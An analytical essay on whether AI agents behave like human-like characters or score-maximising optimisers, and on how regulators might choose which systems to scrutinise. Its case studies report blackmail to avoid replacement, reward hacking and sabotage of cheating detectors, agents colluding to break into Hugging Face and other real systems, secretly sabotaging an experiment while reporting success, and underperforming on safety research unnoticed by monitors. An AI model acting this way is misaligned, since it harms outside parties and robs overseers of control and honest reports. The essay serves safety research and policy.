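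Labelling a system as AI may not be enough, since people can respond to it as a person even when they know what it is. Freire and colleagues suggest that designers use human-like features only as far as a product needs them, and take particular care in medicine, education and therapy. This does not conflict with training a model to have good values, since a company could give a system a considerate character without giving it a human voice, a life story or expressions of need.

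Attachment could also weaken human control. Freire and colleagues note that users may come to see deleting or modifying a chatbot as harming a being with feelings. If many users felt this way about a system that turned out to be dangerous, its developer could face public resistance to shutting it down. And a system that tried to escape control, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would more easily recruit allies among people who already cared about it.

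## Does training by trial and error turn human-like models into single-minded optimisers?

Cohen and Hutter offer reassurance only about imitators, whereas today's leading agents have also gone through long reinforcement learning. The character that a model took from human text may be the best available guide to how the most capable systems will behave if it survives this training, but it will be a poor guide if training on results gradually replaces it.

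### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that models' human-likeness will not survive. He expects every artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a ruthless sociopath unless researchers invent alignment methods that do not yet exist. He defines a ruthless sociopath as a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever it gains by doing so, and does not care whether anyone lives or dies. In an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he reluctantly put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 90%.

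To build up a company over several years or invent a new science, a system has to take a long series of actions that would almost never occur by chance. Byrnes thinks that in practice it can find them in only two ways. One is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system has certain outcomes as goals and searches for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning programs work this second way.

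An imitator is not ruthless by default, because most of the people it copies are not, but a system that searches for ways to achieve an outcome lacks this restraint. If its objective is for a person to be happy, it looks for whatever makes happiness most certain, which might be drugging the person by force. If lying is penalised, it learns to avoid getting caught. This is Goodhart's law again, but Byrnes also appeals to experience. Programmers who built reinforcement-learning agents before language models took over the field found that their agents exploited loopholes unless someone prevented it. He does not object to ruthless search in a chess program or a chip-design tool.

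Byrnes then applies this to language models. He thinks that if they continue to get most of their ability from imitation, they will never go far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence by searching for outcomes. If language models do get that far, he thinks it will be because someone made them search for outcomes too. Either way, he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless by default. He thinks superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI.

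Humans are an obvious counterexample, since they pursue outcomes and have built a civilisation, yet most are not sociopaths. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, which he believes are part of the brain's reward system. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent for a machine, although he is trying to work it out. He therefore uses "by default" to mean what will happen if developers use only the kinds of reward they currently know how to specify.

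### Could a good character survive?

One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that character training could produce something like a very good scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious goals within firm moral limits. The reader thought this character would more likely than not last if developers kept reinforcing it as the system learned. People interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. They also tend to notice when success at a smaller goal has taken them away from what they cared about.

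Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose someone seals millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checks whether they have invented new sciences, as humans have done since the Stone Age without outside help. He doubts that the models could do this by keeping notes. A model from before linear algebra was invented could not master the whole subject just by reading a description of it. The models' weights would have to keep changing, and something would have to decide which new ideas to train on. If the models trained on whatever seemed right to them, their mistakes would accumulate. They could instead train on whatever worked, but then the test of what worked would become their objective, and over the centuries it would dilute everything they had learned from people.

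The two sides disagree about whether a steady minority of training, devoted to character, can shape how a system uses the rest of what it learns. Suppose pre-training counts as one unit of learning and each year in the sealed world adds another, in which the models learn by keeping what works. After 99 years, pre-training makes up only 1% of the total. But if developers devote a tenth of each year's learning to character, its share never falls below 10%. Byrnes fears that a clever system would learn to show good character only where someone might check.

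Another reader pointed out that people who only pretend to care about their friends tend to get caught, and that developers can examine an AI system far more closely than friends can examine each other. Byrnes accepted that reading a system's internal states might help. But he expects such methods to detect scheming but not remove it, because training a system until the warning signs disappear may only teach it to hide them.

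The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is the claim that there are only two explanations. When readers challenged it, he mainly replied that he would probably have heard of a third if one existed. Real agents also combine the two he accepts, searching for actions that succeed but starting from a human-like sense of which actions are worth considering. The search may change their motives a little or a lot, and experiments can measure how much.

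### Have language models stayed within human knowledge?

Byrnes argued in February 2026 that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything people have written about. He admitted to Shapira that he would not have guessed how capable the models had already become.

Later results count against a strong version of his claim. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers of length *n* in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps (discussed in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Experts had widely believed this was impossible, so a system that only repeated human opinion would not have found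 the algorithms.

These results do not pass the sealed-world test, because the models worked on famous problems in established fields and have not built up a new science over generations. But the results make the second half of Byrnes's argument more urgent, because language models have now gone beyond human knowledge in some areas after a great deal of reinforcement learning.

It is hard to estimate how much reinforcement learning contributes to a model's abilities. It now uses at least as much computation as pre-training, but Byrnes thinks computation is the wrong measure. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took ten hours, whereas a network can learn something from every word of a text. He would look instead at how likely the model was to succeed before reinforcement learning. If it already solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training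 makes it succeed almost every time, training has supplied about 10 bits. If its chance was 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the same training result represents about 332 bits, and nobody could have found the solution by letting the original model try repeatedly.

Byrnes said he might be confused if a model showed abilities of that second kind and was still not ruthless. He would probably be confused by a well-behaved model whose written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and definitely by a well-behaved model that had learned everything through reinforcement learning, with no pre-training. Current agents start from pre-training, and people can still mostly read their reasoning, so they are not a decisive test of what he expects from a superintelligence. But they can show whether training on results is already pushing models towards ruthlessness.

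If these agents are human-like characters, their misconduct should resemble that of some kind of person, spread to other behaviour with a similar meaning, and respond to moral considerations. If they are optimisers, they should misbehave wherever it raises their score, misbehave more with further training on results, and respond to moral considerations only when ignoring them would lower their score. Cheating to pass a test fits both accounts, so the details of each case matter more than the fact that a model misbehaved.

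### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, published by Anthropic in June 2025) reports experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model managed email for a fictional company that had given it a goal. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

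On the optimiser account, the model resists replacement because it could no longer pursue its goal, so it should welcome a more capable successor with the same goal. On the character account, the threat of replacement alone may be enough to make it resist, because people fear losing their jobs and their lives, and machines in fiction often fear being switched off. When the researchers changed the emails to say that the new model would pursue the same goal more capably, several models still chose blackmail, which favours the character account. Models also blackmailed the executive when there was no plan to replace them but the company's new aims conflicted with theirs. Both accounts can explain that result, since loyal employees and determined optimisers might each fight a change of direction.

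In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests. If blackmail followed automatically from having a goal, developers could hardly have reduced it without also making the models worse at pursuing goals. However, the experiment is now famous, so newer models might behave better partly because they recognise it.

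### What a model learns when it learns to cheat

The blackmail experiments tested finished models, so they could not show what reinforcement learning had contributed. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which followed a model through training. They gave a pre-trained model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, choosing ones they knew it could cheat on. For example, it could write a program that ended early in a way that made the grader record a pass.

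The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's report that, at the exact point where the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, pretend to be aligned and sabotage research. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of runs.

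The optimiser account predicts more cheating on similar tasks, but it doesn't obviously explain malicious goals in situations where they earn no reward. The character account does, because someone who cheats is more likely to be untrustworthy in other ways. Models that learned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned in a similar way. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model cheated just as often, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards had not changed, so the difference must have come from what the cheating meant in context. This is the best evidence for the character account among the experiments on training.

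But the model did learn to cheat from the rewards, and it developed a bad character along with the cheating. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. Trial and error can therefore change a model's character without removing it, and the damage may not show in conversations, where people usually look for it.

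### Do errors become more consistent?

A single-minded optimiser with the wrong goal would fail in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the errors of more capable models look like this or are closer to accidents. The researchers gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

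Bias comes from mistakes that a model makes every time, and variance comes from mistakes that change between attempts. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16. All of that error is bias, so the model's incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct. All of its error is therefore variance, and its incoherence is 1.

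The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often equally coherent or less so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser one step at a time. As these networks grew, they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

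This counts against the expectation that models become more single-minded as they improve. It gives little support to the character account, since erratic errors need not resemble those of any person. It is also weaker evidence about danger than it may seem, because incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3, its incoherence rises from 50% to 75% even though both have fallen. Most of the tasks also had correct answers that the models had no reason to avoid, so the study could not show how a model behaves when it benefits from doing something its developers did not want. The models also dated from 2025, before agents could pursue one aim for days.

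### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

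OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many received tasks with no legitimate solution and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got them. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

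The optimiser account predicts much of this. The agents went to extraordinary lengths to get a passing score. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely limited what they did. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and others were already attacking. Wijk and colleagues found no attempts to alert a human.

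The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain this way. Many ran experiments that could end their own work and would benefit only the others, and some described this as altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score would not take that risk to help strangers. When one agent hesitated to run an experiment it had promised, another urged it to keep its word, and the first went ahead after citing fairness. This looks like loyalty and peer pressure, which the character account would lead us to expect.

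Supporters of the optimiser account can reply that many of the volunteers thought they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, and that one agent cancelled its experiment when the risk to its own task seemed too high. But having little to lose doesn't explain why the volunteers helped. A simpler explanation is that earlier rewards may have strengthened a habit of helping, since an OpenAI researcher said that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Such a habit would fit either account.

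The agents' moral limits fit neither account well. One agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another objected that emailing the owner of a private dataset would be manipulating a person, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. Yet the objecting agent had been central to the break-in. A pure score-seeker would have sent the email if it seemed useful, and a person with such scruples would probably not have broken into a company. The agents' behaviour is closer to the patchwork of human traits found in other experiments than to one coherent character.

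In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) stresses that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader. This makes the incident weaker evidence for a hidden plan against humanity than its scale suggests, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a real attack.

The investigation had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so their findings cannot show that reinforcement learning caused it.

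### Claude's intrusions and the UK replay

Anthropic looked at training when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, in that they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. It also found that their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

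The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Researchers then showed the same evidence to other copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the history of the task, and those copies recognised much more often that the situation was real. When the researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

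Mythos 5 behaved more like a person who does not want to know the truth than like the agent either account describes. On the optimiser account, the model should not care whether the target is real unless that affects its score, while on the character account, a well-meaning agent should stop once it has good reason to think that people could get hurt. Not wanting to know is a familiar human failing. A pure optimiser has no conscience, so it has no need to convince itself that its actions are harmless.

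The excuses may also have served to mislead monitors, however. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. If training ever rewards reasoning that gets past a monitor, an optimiser will learn to write such reasoning whether or not it has a conscience. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task.

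Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often, as the character account predicts. An unreleased research model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on.

If Byrnes is right, this kind of behaviour should increase during reinforcement learning. Anthropic tested for biased reasoning in 12 simulated situations, with scores from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and about 1.7 near the end. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training attempts and did not become more common as training went on.

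The behaviour that training rewards seems to matter more than the amount of training. Anthropic had created some deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded models only for accepting failure on them. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training, which averaged about 5.2, and continued the training in two ways. The average fell to about 2.8 in the version that received more of these and similar alignment tasks, and to about 4.1 in the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because staff found the model more useful without them, and now considers that a mistake.

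In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit its rewards attacked in 38% of runs. This supports Byrnes's claim that trial and error can make a model ruthless. At least at current levels of ability, it doesn't support his claim that trial and error does so by default.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident in July 2026. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes its findings. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and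 used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The challenge had no apparent solution because of a mistake in its set-up, and Cyber Daily reports that the institute thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The institute itself advises caution in interpreting the incident, partly because of how it designed the test. Impossible tasks therefore played a part both in this incident and in the one at Hugging Face. A person given an impossible task might give up, complain or cheat, but an agent whose training has rewarded only success has had little practice at giving up.

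The institute later replayed the incident and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is the clearest evidence for the optimiser account from the 2026 incidents, because the model could make the moral judgement but did not act on it. It also confirms that a model's answers to moral questions are weak evidence of what it will do during a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much they had really improved.

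### Models that act on their own objections

Some models fail at a task because they disapprove of it, which is almost the opposite of single-mindedly pursuing a score. Lynch and colleagues simulated a laboratory that wanted to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the experiment had already objected that this would leave the model unable to say it withdrew its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. In one run, it replaced the data the procedure depended on with zeros, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

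An agent that only wanted to complete its assigned task would not sabotage it, so the sabotage favours the character account. That character puts their own conscience above honesty. Most of the other models that interfered did so openly, and ten of the twelve models never interfered in secret. But the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and 12 of Gemini's 20 runs included a remark that it might be in a test.

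In another of their scenarios, a company founder paid himself and hid the payment from his investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 behaved like a compliant assistant and removed the payment from the company's records. In another run, where the situation was almost the same, it behaved like a whistleblower and warned the investors behind his back. Neither account predicts which it will do, and this variation is closer to what the *Hot Mess* study describes.

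OpenAI found a related problem in a model it had released. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research to make AI more capable. Its output did not disclose that the work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

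The poorer work was associated with ethical doubts, such as doubts about teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. A model that simply maximised its score would have tried equally hard under both descriptions, so the gap counts against the simplest optimiser account. It fits a character that has moral objections but isn't honest about them.

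The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause, which complicates that reading. So training on results did not weaken the model's apparent values in this case, and may have strengthened them or taught the model to hide their effect on its work. A system with long-term aims of its own would also have a reason to do poor safety research in particular, since people might use that research to control it. The stated doubts make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

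### Why cheating rates differ so much

Training by trial and error does not seem to make all models cheat at similar rates, or to make more capable models cheat more. Gray Swan, a security company, tested models for cheating in 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates of the two Google models differed almost eightfold, and some of the most capable models had the lowest rates.

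This counts against the idea that more capable models inevitably cheat more, but it does not show that models with low rates have good character. A low rate could come from honest motives, from penalties that taught the model which kinds of cheating get caught, or from the model recognising a test. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need scenarios in which cheating would be rewarded, nobody seems to be watching, and the model has no sign that it is in an experiment.

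Even a low rate of cheating leaves some risk when developers run many agents. At a rate of 0.8%, agents would cheat in about 80 of 10,000 runs. In the Hugging Face incident, a single agent set up the main message board that about 1,200 agents came to use.

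## How should safety research and regulation choose which systems to focus on?

The agents involved in the 2026 incidents behaved partly like people and partly like optimisers, so choosing between those two labels would not have helped a funder or regulator much. Several researchers have proposed criteria based on what a system can do, regardless of whether it resembles a human. Most of these criteria also include whether the system makes and carries out its own plans.

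Another option is to sort risks instead of systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks by how the harm arises. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. One language model could contribute to all three. This grouping makes it harder to overlook a kind of harm, but regulators would still need another way to choose which systems to inspect.

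### Five criteria

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) single out "long-term planning agents". They are particularly worried about those trained by reinforcement learning that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, anyone who might withhold the reward is an obstacle.

An invented example shows why it matters how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose an agent earns one point a day, and there is a 10% chance that its overseers will stop the reward after day 10. It could remove the overseers by giving up 5 points. If it plans only ten days ahead, it loses nothing by leaving them in charge. If it plans 1,000 days ahead, leaving them in charge loses it 99 points on average (10% of 990), so it does better by giving up the 5 points to remove them.

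Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing would reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI, a research centre involved in the work, explains in its summary *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) that testers may have to give a system an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would take it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

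Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, looks for three properties together:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents reasonably accurately what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people.

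AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it chose the plan to promote its own objective. But several simpler systems working together can count as a planner.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because it makes mistakes harder to correct. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or stop the cleanup. An AI system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but no more than its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people try to stop it.

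The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes focusing on agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting how people will behave, building coalitions and adjusting plans over several years. An agent with these skills could be dangerous without matching people at everything, because it could pay someone to do a task it could not do itself, such as solving a Rubik's Cube.

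In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He proposes rules that become stricter as a system has more of these properties. A system strong in one of them might need approval before release, depending on its use. A system strong in two would also have to be registered before training, and independent auditors would check it before release. A system strong in all three would need government approval before training and an off switch that nobody could remove.

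In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the term "AGI" is too vague to guide policy. AI progress is uneven, so systems might automate much of the economy before they can fold clothes. The paper recommends watching three capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. The last matters because a large population of AI researchers could improve AI faster than people could check the results.

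### What each criterion includes and misses

The table applies the criteria to three systems. The general optimiser is an imaginary system like the paperclip maximiser.

| Criterion | Biological design model | Current language-model agent | Hypothetical general optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans over long periods far better than people | No; it makes no plans | Not shown; it can work for hours or days, but success over years is unproven | Yes |
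| Advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | No; it has at most part of the first property | Probably, or nearly; it plans, knows about its situation and rivals experts at some powerful tasks | Yes |
| Better than the best human groups at real-world strategy | No | No | Yes, if it has the resources to act |
| High autonomy, generality and intelligence | Intelligence only | Probably all three under Aguirre's rules, though not at the level he calls "full" AGI | Yes |
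| Specific dangerous capabilities | Partly; it can design genomes but cannot do a virologist's other work | Yes for cyberattacks, probably for virology, not yet for fully autonomous AI research | Yes |

All five criteria include the general optimiser, so they differ mainly in which existing systems they include. The biological design model meets none of the criteria that require planning or strategy, although a person could use it to help cause an epidemic. Carlsmith's criteria and those of Cohen and colleagues were written to address loss of control, so excluding this model reflects their limited scope and is not a mistake. But a regulator who used only one of them would leave such models unregulated.

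Current language-model agents are the hardest case. Nothing suggests that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had a multi-year plan or could outmanoeuvre a government. A regulator waiting for signs of superhuman strategic ability would therefore have had no reason to act before the break-in.

Readers of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* objected that if people use AI to improve their own strategy, the best human groups become harder to beat, and AI systems might never pass the threshold however powerful they become. The author accepted that the threshold would move, but expected AI systems to be able to copy many of the improvements. Another reader pointed out that a clever agent on a laptop with little money could not do much. The author replied that the criterion concerns action, so it already accounts for the agent's resources. This definition is sensible, but it means the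 same software could pass or fail depending on how much money and access someone gives it.

Carlsmith says he has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. His own threshold is fairly low and includes some systems that may not be very threatening, so it is more useful for deciding which systems to examine than which to ban. The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose needs a more exact threshold than "sufficiently capable".

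Aguirre's rules cover more of today's systems, but counting properties can rank a less dangerous system above a more dangerous one. A design model that could produce a pandemic virus would have only one of the three properties, while a mediocre office assistant might have two. His rules partly allow for this, because the requirements for a system with one property depend on its risk and use.

Hendrycks and colleagues' criterion does not account for how a system tends to behave, so two models with equal hacking skill would count as equally dangerous even if their cheating rates differed as widely as those in Gray Swan's tests. Their list also leaves out persuasion and long-term planning, though their wider strategy does address loss of control.

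It makes sense to ask separately whether a system could help someone cause mass harm and whether it could stop people from correcting it. A biological design model may be able to do the first but not the second. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can be more certain that a narrow system could not resist correction if they choose its subject carefully. A system with no expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking could not escape human control by itself, even if it were superhuman at its own task. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that, besides the risk of collusion, a narrow agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

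### How the choice changes the research

If an agent's behaviour comes mostly from a human-like character, developers should work on that character. Researchers can write down how the agent should behave, train it to behave that way, and test whether the training still holds when the task is long, the format is unusual or cheating would be easy. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that an agent can behave well in ordinary conversation and still behave badly in other settings.

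Publishing the standard helps outsiders check whether a system meets it. Suppose a company states that its agent should report an impossible task instead of looking for a way around it. If the agent then breaks into another company's computers to finish the task, it has clearly violated the standard. Without a published standard, the company could say it had wanted a persistent agent.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a standard based on law, because people will not agree on a complete theory of ethics before they use AI agents. They propose that agents should take reasonable care not to harm the public, should not lie, and should be loyal to the people they work for. For example, an agent selling a car could try to get the car's owner a good price, but could not say the car had never been in an accident if it knew otherwise. Many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish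 for an AI system, so they focus on preventing the acts those laws forbid. These duties would apply to both a human-like character and a ruthless optimiser. But the threat of punishment may not deter an AI system, so developers would still have to train it to comply or block actions that break the rules.

If the main danger is an optimiser, research on rewards matters more. Developers need to find out what their scoring encourages. They can look for loopholes before training begins. They can also add impossible tasks and reward the system for accepting failure on them, as Anthropic did with Claude.

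Better rewards will not prevent every mistake, so developers also need to limit agents' autonomy. They can restrict how long an agent works before someone reviews its work, which tools it can use, and which actions need approval. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "action firewalls", which check what an agent is about to do and block harmful actions. They also warn that people who have to approve every small step may start clicking "accept" automatically. For military systems, they think requiring human approval for the most serious actions may be more useful than requiring it for every minor one.

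Character training and reward design would do little to stop a person from deliberately misusing a biological design tool. Such a tool needs controls on access and supply. Developers can check who a customer is and why they need the tool, so that a vaccine laboratory can use it but an anonymous visitor cannot. They can also filter dangerous requests and watch for suspicious patterns of use. These measures work poorly if developers publish the model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy without the checks, and the developers cannot recall it.

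Supply controls limit access to what an attacker needs besides the model. They include screening DNA orders, and governments can also track advanced AI chips to keep them from terrorists. Chip controls are probably less useful against a small design model, which needs much less computing power than a leading language model.

Some work helps with several kinds of system. Protecting a model's weights makes it harder for criminals to steal a design tool and harder for an agent to copy itself to another computer. DNA screening can stop a dangerous order whether it comes from a person or an AI agent. Tests of hacking ability are useful whether the concern is misuse or escape, and reliable records of what agents do would help investigators whatever the agents' motives. Such work is a good choice for a funder who is unsure which kind of system to focus on.

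### Why the largest risk need not get the next dollar

Deciding which systems are most dangerous does not settle how to spend money, because a small risk may be much easier to reduce than a large one. As an invented example, suppose general agents account for 80% of all AI risk and narrow tools for the other 20%. If a million dollars would remove either 0.1% of the risk from general agents or 0.6% of the risk from narrow tools, spending it on narrow tools would reduce total risk more, by 0.12% rather than 0.08%.

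General agents: 80 × 0.1% = 0.08 percentage points of total risk

Narrow tools: 20 × 0.6% = 0.12 percentage points of total risk

The money does more good if spent on narrow tools, even though general agents are four times as dangerous. This could happen if many people already work on general agents while a few cheap precautions for narrow tools remain undone. But a second million spent on narrow tools might remove only 0.3% of their risk. That would reduce the total risk by about 0.06 points, and the second million would be better spent on general agents.

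Work that reduces both risks could do better still. If a million dollars spent on protecting model weights removed 0.07% of the risk from general agents and 0.4% of the risk from narrow tools, the total reduction would be 0.056 + 0.08 = 0.136 points.

The answer also depends on how the total risk is divided between narrow tools and general agents. Under the original figures for how much of each risk a million dollars can remove, the money is better spent on narrow tools unless general agents account for more than about 86% of the total. Someone who put that share at 95% would spend it on general agents instead. People who agree about how well each project works can therefore still disagree about which to fund.

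Evidence may narrow that disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result suggests that some research, such as studies of whether longer reinforcement learning weakens a model's character, is worth funding because it could change how people divide the remaining funding.

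### Where the law draws the line

Regulators need a threshold that companies can check before releasing a model, and often before training it. Laws have relied heavily on the amount of computing used in training because it is easy to measure. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 17 trillion fragments of text would take about that much computing, using the common rule of thumb of six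 operations per parameter for each fragment.

A specialised model can exceed the threshold and still fall outside the definition if it lacks broad abilities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives models for transcription, weather forecasting and gaming as examples. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as notifying the Commission and keeping the model safe and secure. The Act as passed in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

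The United States, by contrast, set a stricter reporting threshold for one kind of narrow model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Suppose a company used 10²⁴ operations to train a model that writes virus genomes. The American order would have required the company to report it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models probably would not apply, because the model produces genetic sequences and has no broad abilities. The lower American threshold reflected the fact that a fairly small model can be dangerous if it specialises in the wrong subject. In this respect, the order was closer than the EU's rules to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues.

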